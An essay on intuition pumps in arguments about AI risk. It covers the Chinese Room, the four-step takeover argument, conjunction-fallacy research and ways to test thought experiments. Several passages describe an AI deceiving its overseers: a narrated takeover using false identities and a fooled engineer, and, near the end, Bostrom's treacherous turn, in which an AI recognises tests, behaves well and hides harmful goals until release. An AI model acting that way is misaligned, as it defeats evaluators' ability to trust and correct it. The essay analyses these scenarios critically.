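# Intuition Pumps in AI Risk Arguments and How to Test Them

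## What is an intuition pump, and where do AI risk arguments use them?

Much of the debate about the dangers of advanced AI relies on short imagined cases. A common one goes like this. Suppose a company trains an AI model that can do everything a skilled engineer does at a computer. Copying software costs almost nothing, so the company runs a million copies at once, day and night. Surely whoever or whatever directs that workforce could outdo any firm and perhaps any government.

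A story like this is an intuition pump, an imagined case designed to produce a strong judgment in favour of a conclusion. The term comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The teller describes a scene and lets the listener supply the conclusion, rather than deriving it from premises. In *An Introduction to Intuition Pumps*, Dennett compares such stories to Aesop's fables, since each is supposed to have a moral, and calls them "persuasion machines".

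A bridging premise connects the imaginary scene to the moral about the real world. It is the often unstated claim that what holds in the imagined case also holds in the real one. For the copied engineer, the premise is roughly that a million instances (an instance, or copy, is one running process of a model) would form an organisation in the way a million engineers might. A reader can accept every detail of the story and still doubt this premise.

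### Dennett, Searle and the Chinese Room

Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in 1980 to attack an argument against AI. The argument came from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which set out to refute what Searle called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states. He did not object to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. His immediate target was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about simple stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a program of this type could answer no, although this isn't stated in the story.

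Searle imagines doing the program's job by hand. He sits alone in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols to other symbols purely by their shapes. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. He follows the rules and hands back more symbols, which the people outside read as answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. They could pass the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if it can pass for human in written conversation. Yet he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand any either. He concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

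*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed Searle's article with 27 commentaries, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. In one of them, *The milk of human intentionality*, Dennett (1980) called the Chinese Room an intuition pump, which he described as "not, typically, an engine of discovery, but a persuader or pedagogical tool". He added that he loved to use intuition pumps himself, but complained that Searle had won agreement by presenting the case misleadingly.

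The complaint is easiest to see in the debate over what Searle called the systems reply. This reply holds that the man is only one part of a larger system, which also contains the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and would still not understand Chinese. Searle also found it hard to see how anyone could believe that adding "bits of paper" to a person who knows no Chinese might produce a system that understands it.

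Dennett criticized those three words in a 1982 exchange of letters with Searle in The New York Review of Books. He suggested picturing a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff. He thought this picture was fairer because a program able to pass any Turing test would be many orders of magnitude larger than anything then written. With the library in mind, he argued, the idea that the whole might have powers its parts lack no longer sounds silly. Searle replied that he had never supposed the program to be small and that its size was irrelevant. He argued that a system as big as the Library of Congress still has only rules for shuffling symbols and no way of attaching meaning to them.

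Searle may be right about meaning, and his point about rules and symbols does not depend on how much paper the reader pictures. But the reader's feeling that the systems reply is absurd may well depend on it, and much of the argument's persuasive force comes from that feeling. The amount of paper is a knob, meaning a detail that one can change to see whether the judgment changes with it. Dennett credits the metaphor to the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter. Other philosophers wrote stories that encourage the opposite intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one from 1984 by David Cole, who imagines that each of his neurons is conscious. The neurons would wrongly find it implausible that squirting chemicals at one another could produce somebody who understands English.

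### From persuader to thinking tool

Dennett changed his account of his own term. In remarks that John Brockman published as *Intuition Pumps* (1996), he said that its first use "was derogatory" and that intuition pumps are stories, not arguments. He also counted Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon among them and called such stories the real legacy of the history of philosophy. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), the title of both a book and a lecture, he presented them as thinking tools that can delude a careless user, and he denied that he had meant the term disparagingly. He thought that their quality ranged from excellent to doubtful, and that outright deception was rare.

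*The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* compares Dennett's statements from 1980 and 2013 and argues that his view expanded, so that he came to see pumps as tools for research and not only for persuasion. That seems right, although the 1980 passage was already more favorable to pumps than Dennett's later description of it suggests. On the 2013 view, a well-made pump can be valuable in two ways. It blocks a tempting error if the judgment it produces is reliable, and it helps readers find what is wrong with its presuppositions if the judgment still seems dubious.

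In one of Dennett's own examples, a young child says that her father is a doctor, and the reader has to decide whether she understands what she is saying. She may know that he cures sick people but not know what a quack or an unlicensed practitioner is. Most readers conclude that understanding comes in degrees. As the essay points out, they would think the same if the word were different, or if the speaker were an adult who still had something to learn about the subject.

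Some philosophers would limit how intuition pumps are used. *Thought Experiments Considered Harmful* (2014) accepts that thought experiments can suggest hypotheses and expose flaws in theories, but argues that they do damage when people treat the resulting intuitions as evidence, because intuitions lack the reliability and causal connection to the world that evidence should have. Some critics accuse Dennett of discarding obvious intuitions to suit his view of science. Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, call this a misreading and argue that he kept intuitions as tools but wanted philosophers to test and revise them in the light of science. The dispute is sharpest over consciousness, where it is unclear what to measure, but many of the AI stories concern measurable things, such as how much a team produces when it doubles in size.

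### Analogies, models and forecasts

Writers on AI mix intuition pumps with analogies, models and forecasts, often on the same page, but each calls for a different kind of criticism.

An analogy takes a known case and infers that a similar one will go the same way. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a popular introduction from 2016, observes that humans keep lions in zoos even though lions are bigger, stronger and faster. It suggests that a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, might have a similar advantage over us. Lions and zoos exist, so a critic can look for relevant differences between the two cases. The analogy becomes an intuition pump when the FAQ goes on to imagine lions speculating about what humans might accomplish.

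In a model, the author states the assumptions precisely enough for anyone to calculate what follows, and to change an assumption and calculate again. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes a small one that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published in 1996. Assume that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and that AI researchers of human ability take over the work, running on the very computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

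2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

at which point speed is, on paper, infinite. Chalmers notes that physics rules out infinity, though speed might still climb far beyond its present level. The assumption that carries the result is that every doubling needs the same amount of work. Suppose instead that each one needs r times as much work as the last. The total time is then 4/(2 − r) years as long as r is below 2. With r = 1 that gives the original four years, and with r = 1.5 it gives eight. At r = 2 each doubling takes two years for ever and there is no explosion. Nobody would find that threshold by imagining a very fast researcher.

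A forecast is a claim about the actual world with a date or a probability, so events can count against it. Chalmers lists several, including the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of a singularity (runaway improvement of the kind just described) by 2021. Neither prediction came true. Chalmers himself put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one-half. The story of the million engineers has no date or probability, so it can't be checked against events in this way.

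### The four steps of the risk argument

People who fear a catastrophe from AI disagree about a great deal, but the usual argument has four steps:

1. Capability: people build very capable AI systems.
2. Goals: some of these systems are misaligned, meaning that what they pursue differs from what their developers or users intend.
3. Power: the misaligned systems could overpower humanity if they tried.
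4. Takeover: they do so.

Chalmers explains that setting an argument out like this makes clear what an opponent has to deny. He splits the capability step into three stages: AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than any human, and AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In his argument, each transition happens "absent defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

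Chalmers also stipulates that intelligence, for this purpose, means only behaviour. So even if Searle's Chinese Room argument is entirely sound, it doesn't affect the risk argument, because a machine that produced superintelligent outputs without understanding anything would still transform the world.

The best-known stories sort by step roughly as follows.

| Story | Step it serves | What remains to settle |
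|---|---|---|
| An army of AI researchers who build better AI researchers | Capability | Whether experiments or computing power hold the cycle back |
| Comparisons with animals and with evolution | Goals | Whether training an AI is enough like natural selection |
| One skilled person copied a million times; a data centre full of geniuses | Power, and capability if the copies do AI research | Whether the copies' work adds up |
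| A mind that infers physics from a falling apple | Power | How much the available data can reveal |
| Humans and lions | Power | Whether intelligence wins from a weak starting position |
| A narrated takeover, told from first move to last | Takeover | Whether the system would try, and whether anyone would stop it |

Most of the famous cases concern the power step. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky makes clear that his version covers only that step. He argues that even without superintelligence, AIs with human-like skills and a population comparable to humanity's would be "a civilization-level problem" if they were seeking to disempower us. His overview page, *Cold Takes on AI*, repeats the condition, saying that advanced AI could bring down civilisation "if (for whatever reason) it were pointed toward that goal". Both statements assume the goals step. The example of many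 AI copies doesn't support the steps beyond power, so a reader who finishes the essay convinced that AI will probably destroy humanity has supplied those steps themselves.

The probability of the whole argument is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated assuming the earlier steps hold. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone assigns 0.8 to capability, 0.3 to goals, 0.5 to power and 0.3 to takeover. The product is 0.036. A story that made them certain of the power step would raise the product to 0.072, which is the highest it can go unless the probability of another step also rises.

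Sceptics use intuition pumps too. The FAQ cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison makes the capability step seem less plausible, or at least less urgent. The FAQ replies with a story in which a hundred colonists double their number every twenty years on a planet with room for ten billion, and decide to worry only when Mars is three-quarters full. It says they reach that point in year 458 and the limit in year 464, but at that rate they would reach 7.5 billion after about 523 years and ten billion after about 532. The moral still holds, since the colonists get less than a decade's warning after five centuries of growth. But readers can easily miss the error because they have already accepted the story's point.

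### Faster, more numerous or better

The stories about capability and power also differ in what makes the machine superior. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. The definitions below follow the EA Forum entries *Speed superintelligence*, *Collective superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence*, which cite the book.

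A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The FAQ's example starts with an AI as able as Einstein, running on the hardware that AlphaGo used to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The example then moves the AI to that year's fastest supercomputer, which was about two hundred times as powerful. If the AI made a revolutionary breakthrough every five years on the original hardware, it would make one about every nine days on the supercomputer, which the FAQ rounds to a week.

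Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across a wide range of very general fields. The copied engineer fits this definition only if the copies together perform that well, which their number alone does not guarantee. A million copies that repeat one another's work or wait for the same laboratory would not qualify.

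A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. The stories of the falling apple and the lions are about this kind of superintelligence. It is the hardest kind to picture because the listener cannot think the thoughts in question, so storytellers tend to use less intelligent animals, such as lions or mice, and ask the listener to extrapolate upwards.

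Chalmers stresses that gains in speed and gains in intelligence are logically independent. He mentions growth in the number of AI researchers as a further possibility. The image of a data centre full of geniuses combines large numbers with high intelligence, and usually with speed. Someone who finds it compelling might try removing these features one at a time.

### Possibility, probability and size

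The same story can support claims of very different strength, and tellers do not always say which they have in mind.

A possibility claim is a claim that something can happen, such as "AI could defeat all of us combined." Stories are most useful for supporting claims of this kind, because a single coherent case that fits the known facts is enough. Searle made the opposite kind of claim, that a program can never suffice for understanding. Dennett argued in 2013 only that the Chinese Room fails to prove this, not that the AI of Searle's day understood anything.

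A probability claim is a claim that something is likely. The FAQ makes one when it argues that AI may well go from below human level to far above it within a few years. Its evidence is that no Go program had beaten a professional in a fair game as of September 2015, yet six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. This is one striking event, but a base rate has to come from a reference class, the full set of comparable cases, which here would include the tasks on which machines improved slowly.

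"Two hundred times as many breakthroughs" is a size claim, meaning a claim about how large an effect would be. It assumes that Einstein spent the whole five years thinking. If he had instead spent a tenth of that time waiting for observations that no computer could speed up, the waiting would still take six months, while the thinking would shrink to about eight days. The overall gain would then drop from two hundredfold to a little under tenfold.

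## Does vividness make a claim seem more likely than it is?

A detailed story can show that something could happen, but it can also make it seem likely. Consider a narrated AI takeover in which the system rents servers under a false name, makes money by trading and fools one particular engineer. Each detail helps readers picture the takeover but makes the story as told less probable, because it is one more thing that has to happen. Experiments going back to the 1970s suggest that people often judge a story more likely when it has more details.

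### Added detail

For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

A and B together can't be more probable than A alone, because P(B given A) can't exceed 1. This is the conjunction rule. Suppose a story has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who considers the steps one at a time will find each of them likely, and may not notice that the whole story probably won't happen.

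In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called judgments that break this rule the "conjunction fallacy". Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

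To test whether students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, Tversky and Kahneman reworded the option to cover Linda whether or not she was a feminist. In a new group, 57% still made the error. When asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% of students chose the worse bet. Statistical training helped more, with the error rate falling to 36% among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

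Linda resembles a feminist, and the students seem to have judged probability by resemblance. Stories about AI risk rely more on causes and motives, but these can mislead in the same way. In another of the problems, the police are investigating Mr P., a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. One group of students ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee, and another the possibility that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. Only 23% of the first group ranked the killing as more likely than Mr P. being a drug addict, compared with 50% of the second. Yet adding a motive can't make the killing more likely, because it excludes killings for revenge, self-defence or any other reason. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to make an act seem more likely when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and isn't obvious beforehand. A good takeover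 story usually gives the AI a motive of this kind.

They also tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average (geometric mean) estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events together, more than three times as high.

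None of the forecasters contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. Mentioning Poland may have reminded the second group of a plausible route to a suspension that the first group had overlooked. In that case, 0.14% was too low and the extra detail corrected the oversight. The Istanbul data can't rule this out. This explanation is less able to account for the Linda result, because the same students saw both statements side by side.

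Critics have also questioned the wording of the problems. Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued many such biases disappear when a problem asks about frequencies (how many people out of a hundred?) instead of the probability of a single case. If so, the fallacy depends more on how the question is asked than on a fixed defect of the mind. But takeover stories normally give no frequencies, so their readers may still be prone to it.

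*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the lesson to futurists and invites readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions. Counting details is a fair test of a prediction, but it can be unfair to a story told only to support the claim that something is possible. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and establishing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities.

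### Imagining an event

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even without any new detail. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Asking some of the students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference. A second study, which asked 93 students about a college football team's prospects, had mixed results. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better season record.

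Imagining can also affect what people do. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a reprint of a 1985 paper) describes an experiment in which homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

People who follow the AI debate meet similar takeover stories repeatedly, so the effect of repetition matters too. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, had 30 students imagine positive, negative and neutral encounters with people they knew, in familiar places, within the next five years. On the day of the test, the students imagined some of these events once and others four times, then rated how plausible each was on a five-point scale. Negative events averaged 2.27 after one imagining and 2.77 after four, and positive events averaged 2.47 and 2.81. These effects are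 fairly large by the standards of psychology (d = 0.89 and 0.72, where d is the difference in standard deviations). The difference for neutral events was small enough to be chance.

After imagining events once, the students found emotional events less plausible than neutral ones. After imagining them four times, they found all three kinds about equally plausible. Repetition closed the gap but did not make emotional events seem more plausible than neutral ones, so the results don't clearly show that it makes frightening events seem too plausible. The initial gap may have been reasonable. When the researchers asked half of the students about the next five years, they expected only 18% of their daily experiences to be negative and 44% to be neutral. The imagined events were also small and personal, such as a meeting with a friend. Whether repeatedly reading about the end of civilisation has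 the same effect is a guess, though not a wild one.

### Beasts and viruses

Metaphors can influence people's judgement even though they are shorter than stories. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city, with identical statistics. Asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group and 56% of the virus group proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, while the rest favoured social reform. A second experiment, in which the two versions differed by a single word, found almost the same gap, 71% against 54%. Only 3% of the students in the first experiment named the metaphor as important to their answer, and most pointed to the statistics.

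Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, later found no effect of the metaphor in any of four experiments, the largest of which had over 1,000 participants. They added a neutral version that described crime only as a "problem". In the two experiments that measured opinions beforehand, reading about crime moved people towards enforcement whichever word they saw.

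Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the disagreement came from one of the five available answers, developing neighbourhood watch programmes. People rated this answer as leaning towards enforcement in 2011 but towards reform by 2014. Among the 350 people in the largest follow-up experiment who read the original text with a metaphor, the same responses put enforcement about six points lower after "beast" than after "virus" under the old classification, but about five points higher under the new one.

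Thibodeau and Boroditsky then avoided the problem by offering 521 new participants only two options, street patrols or education reform. In the beast group, 61% chose patrols, compared with 53% in the virus group. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) reported a successful replication with 115 people, but the effect was significant only in a one-tailed test that left out mixed answers. It disappeared under the original method of analysis.

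The effect is probably real, but at five to eight points it is much smaller than the 18-point gap that made the experiment famous. For comparison, Republicans and Democrats in the two-option experiment differed by about 22 points. The experiments also measured which policies people preferred, not how likely they thought anything was. They give some reason to watch for loaded words such as "genius", "army" or "tool" in writing about AI, but they don't give reason to think that one word determines what readers believe.

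### Arguments about AI risk

Researchers have begun to measure opinions about AI risk before and after people meet the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. They answered questions about how large the risk was, how much priority it deserved and how confident they were, and the researchers compared people by how well they already knew the subject. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts rated nine statements before and after a reading. One statement was that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans at every kind of task) is too far away to worry about.

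Designs like these can measure how much a talk or text changes people's views, but not how much of the change is due to vividness. A talk includes arguments, evidence, stories and the speaker's manner, any of which might change someone's mind. To isolate the effect of a story, an experimenter would have to give one group the argument with the story and another group the same argument without it, much as Tversky and Kahneman did with the invasion of Poland. Without that comparison, the belief that vivid stories inflate people's estimates of AI risk is a reasonable extrapolation from studies about bank tellers, elections and imagined meetings with friends, but it gives no basis for estimating the size of the effect.

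### Experts

Even experts can judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 practising physicians descriptions of patients and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. For a patient with a blood clot in the lung, the physicians tended to rank shortness of breath together with partial paralysis above partial paralysis alone, because shortness of breath is typical of the condition. Across five such problems, an average of 91% broke the conjunction rule. When the researchers showed a further group of physicians their errors, most were surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

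Philosophers are a closer comparison, since they use imagined cases in their work. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented pairs of moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. One pair came from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone either diverts it towards one person or pushes a man into its path. Order had a similar-sized effect on all three groups. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and consider other ways of describing the case. The pause didn't reduce the effects, and philosophers who reported expertise on those issues were just as susceptible.

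In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), the philosopher Edouard Machery argues from findings of this sort that philosophers should suspend judgment about many of their cases, because people's verdicts vary with how a case is presented and with their own background. He thinks verdicts are least reliable when a case is far from ordinary life or separates features that normally occur together. The copied engineer of the AI stories fits that description well, since the story keeps an engineer's skill and removes the salary, the need for sleep and the single body. But Machery's conclusion applies only partly to these stories, because researchers can measure what a thousand copies of a model produce, whereas no experiment can settle whether it is wrong to push the man.

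### Risks that are hard to picture

If an event seems more likely when it is easy to imagine, it should seem less likely when it is hard to imagine. Sherman and colleagues found that trying to imagine a disease's symptoms made people think they were less likely to get it when the symptoms were hard to imagine. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes a similar pattern among mock jurors in a murder case, where the defendant claimed that a DNA match was a coincidence. Jurors gave this claim less weight when they couldn't easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

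Underestimating risks that are hard to picture matters as much as overestimating vivid ones, and this error probably favours sceptics of AI risk more often. A robot army is easy to picture and has been in many films. It is much harder to picture thousands of institutions handing over decisions to AI systems, one at a time and each for a sensible reason, until nobody can take them back. It is harder still to picture the plans of a mind much better than one's own. Someone who says "I just can't see how it would happen" may have found a flaw in the argument, or may only be unable to picture the outcome. A vivid image can also support the sceptic directly, as in Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars.

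Numbers can produce the same error. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told participants that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from flea bites, then asked them to rate the likelihood of infection on an unmarked scale from 0 to 100. People who read about one kind of flea gave an average rating of 56, and those who read a list of seven kinds gave an average of 61. When the list also included a chance for each kind, such as 8%, the average fell to 48, even though the chances added up to 58%.

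In another of their experiments, one group read that a drug gave 70% of people a headache by acting on a protein. The other group read the same thing, plus that a further 0.001% got a headache through a different protein. The second group judged the risk to be lower, although it was slightly higher. The researchers argue that small numbers lead people to think about why an outcome might not occur, and that people combine these thoughts in a way closer to averaging than adding. A report that breaks AI risk into many routes and gives each a small probability could therefore reassure its readers even if the total is alarming.

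### When multiplying steps misleads

The arithmetic that deflates a vivid story can go wrong too, usually in one of three ways.

Someone may estimate each step on its own and then multiply as if the steps were independent. Take five steps that each have an 80% chance overall. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the world is of a kind in which each step has a 95% chance, and a 25% chance that it is of a kind in which each has a 35% chance. The average for each step is still 80%, but the chance of all five is

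0.75 × 0.95⁵ + 0.25 × 0.35⁵ ≈ 58%,

not 33%. The steps tend to succeed or fail together because they share a cause. The steps of the AI risk argument plausibly share causes as well. A system capable enough to overpower humanity would also be better at hiding its intentions, for example. Estimating each step given the earlier ones, as the four-step argument requires, avoids the mistake, but people find this hard when those earlier steps strike them as far-fetched.

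Splitting a step into smaller ones can also wrongly lower the total probability. If a step has an 80% chance and an analyst splits it into two equally likely parts, each part should get about 89%. But an analyst who uses 80% to mean "likely" might give each part 80% as well. Cutting a chain of five such steps into ten would then lower its probability from 33% to 11%. A sceptic who keeps adding conditions to a story in this way makes it seem less likely than it is, which is the opposite of the storyteller's mistake.

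The most important of the three mistakes is to treat the probability of one story as the probability of its outcome. Imagine ten independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 5% chance. A critic could rightly call each one unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the routes share causes, the total is lower, since they will tend to occur together or not at all. Tversky and Kahneman warned in 1983 that judging by scenarios favours an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure.

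That warning applies to optimists as well as pessimists. An AI company's account of how it will develop superintelligence safely is also a story with several steps. If the plan depends on five safeguards all working, and each independently has an 80% chance of working, it fails about two times in three. It can fail in ways that nobody has described, whereas a particular takeover story comes true only if every one of its steps happens.

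### What to do with a feeling of certainty

Someone who finishes a takeover story feeling certain of disaster has good reason to distrust that certainty, because a well-made story could have produced it whether or not disaster was likely. For the same reason, learning that a story is manipulative is no evidence that its conclusion is false. A reader who thought the risk was 10% before the story, felt it was 90% afterwards and then learned about the conjunction fallacy should go back to 10%, not to zero, and adjust from there only for new information in the story, such as a route to takeover they had never considered. Someone who dismissed the risk because they couldn't picture it also needs an estimate that rests on something else, since being unable to picture something is very weak evidence against it.

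## What tests show whether an intuition pump supports its conclusion?

A reader who distrusts the feeling a story produces still has to decide whether its conclusion is true. This is hard because an imagined case contains no observations. Yet scientists have learned from imagined cases for centuries, and philosophers disagree about how that is possible.

### How an imagined case can teach anything

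Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. Galileo imagined tying a light musket ball to a heavy cannonball. The two together weigh more than the cannonball alone, so on Aristotle's view they should fall faster than it does. But the musket ball falls more slowly and should hold the cannonball back, so they should also fall more slowly than the cannonball alone. The natural way to resolve this contradiction is to conclude that all bodies fall at the same speed, which Galileo could do without dropping anything.

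The philosopher of science Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, holds that a thought experiment of this kind is an ordinary argument in picturesque form. Pure thought can only transform what people already know, so anything a story teaches about the world must rest on premises that came from experience, even if the teller never mentions them. One of his examples is Einstein's 1912 spinning disk. A measuring rod laid along the rim moves in the direction of its length, so it shrinks according to special relativity, and more rods fit round the rim. A rod laid along a radius moves sideways and keeps its length. Anyone who measures the disk will therefore find a circumference of more than π times the diameter, which contradicts Euclid. The argument can be written as a list of premises without losing anything, and the evidence for it is the evidence for special relativity.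 Norton grants that the picturesque form has special rhetorical powers, but he denies that it can justify anything the bare argument can't.

Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, thinks that a few thought experiments do more than present arguments. Galileo used no new observations, and logic alone didn't give him his result. Logic doesn't rule out that bodies fall at speeds that depend on their colour, since tying two red bodies together doesn't make a redder one. Brown concludes that Galileo perceived a law of nature with "the mind's eye", much as some mathematicians believe they perceive truths about numbers. Norton has rebuilt such thought experiments as arguments, but Brown doesn't think this shows that we reason by those arguments. Even if our judgments of who is bigger always agreed with a count of molecules, it wouldn't follow that we count molecules.

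Norton's best answer is that people know when eyesight is likely to fail, for example in poor light, but have no comparable way of telling when the mind's eye has misperceived a law.

The dispute matters less for AI than for physics. Brown claims this sort of insight for only a few thought experiments, and the power of a million copied engineers is not plausibly a law that we can simply see to be true. Even Galileo's case needs a bridging premise. Brown notes that a real cannonball lands before a musket ball released at the same moment. Galileo's conclusion that all bodies fall at the same rate is exactly true only in a vacuum, so anyone who applies it to a tower in Pisa assumes that the air makes little difference.

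*Intuition Pumps and the Proper Use of Thought Experiments* (Brendel, 2005) also argues that thought experiments can be turned into explicit arguments, and it offers criteria for telling legitimate ones from bad intuition pumps. Brendel warns of the "dangerous suggestive power of misleading intuitions". On her view and Norton's, the strength of an intuition does not show how strong the case is.

### When one thing is a guide to another

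Galileo's imaginary cannonball is the same sort of thing as a real one. AI stories usually reason from something familiar, such as a company or a scheming courtier, to a kind of machine that nobody has observed, so the premise linking the two is an analogy.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for inferring by analogy. Counting similarities doesn't work, because some similarities make the conclusion less likely. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so scientists have suggested that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is frozen too, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold is bad for life, so this extra similarity makes life on present-day Mars less likely.

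In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for an acceptable analogy. The two cases must share observable features, those features must be causally connected to the feature one wants to infer, and the cases must not differ in anything essential to that connection. For a long time physicists very successfully treated heat as a fluid. By Hesse's standard the analogy became unacceptable once they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

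Her conditions are a little too strict. Mathematicians reason well by analogy where no causes are involved, and Benjamin Franklin argued well from laboratory sparks to lightning before anyone knew the causes. Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, loosens her requirements into two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the familiar case between the known similarities and the further feature. The second, potential for generalization, requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no known critical difference that would break it.

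These conditions help test reassuring analogies as well as frightening ones. Suppose someone argues that AI companies can test their products before selling them, as drug companies do, because this works tolerably well for drugs. Good trial results are a sign that a drug is safe partly because a drug can't tell that it is in a trial. If an AI system can recognise a test and has some reason to behave differently in one, good test results are less reliable evidence that it is safe. We have to examine the system itself to find out whether it can, however similar drugs and software are in other ways.

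The encyclopedia also distinguishes two meanings of "plausible": that a conclusion has some degree of probability, or only that it deserves investigation. Many good analogies in science were meant to show the latter. A story about AI may likewise show that its conclusion deserves investigation without giving any basis for a numerical probability.

The rest of this section sets out seven tests, which apply equally to stories told by worriers and by sceptics:

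1. Write out the premises, including the bridging premise.
2. Turn the knobs.
3. Build an equally good story for the opposite conclusion.
4. Collect the whole reference class.
5. Put numbers on each step.
6. Derive a prediction and check it.
7. Ask whether the same reasoning would prove something known to be false.

### Write out the premises

A story of Nick Bostrom's, which he calls the treacherous turn, makes a good specimen. Engineers fear that a new AI might be dangerous, so they keep it in a closed, simulated environment and test it there. The AI has harmful goals but understands what the engineers are doing. It behaves well until they release it, and reveals its goals only when nobody can stop it. Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, examines the role of this story in Bostrom's case for taking AI risk seriously. Written out, it goes roughly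 as follows:

1. Some AI system will have goals that harm people.
2. It will recognise that people are testing it.
3. It will work out that behaving well in the tests serves its goals.
4. It will be able to keep this up, and hide its reasons, until nobody can stop it.
5. So people can't infer from a system's good behaviour in tests that it is safe.

The bridging premise is that an AI produced by training would plan the way a clever human prisoner would in its place. Listeners tend to assume this without noticing, because they have imagined themselves in the box.

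Writing the story out also shows that the last line is ambiguous. It could mean that passing the tests doesn't guarantee safety, which only requires the earlier lines to be possible. Or it could mean that test results are worthless, a much stronger claim that requires line 4 to be true of nearly every dangerous system.

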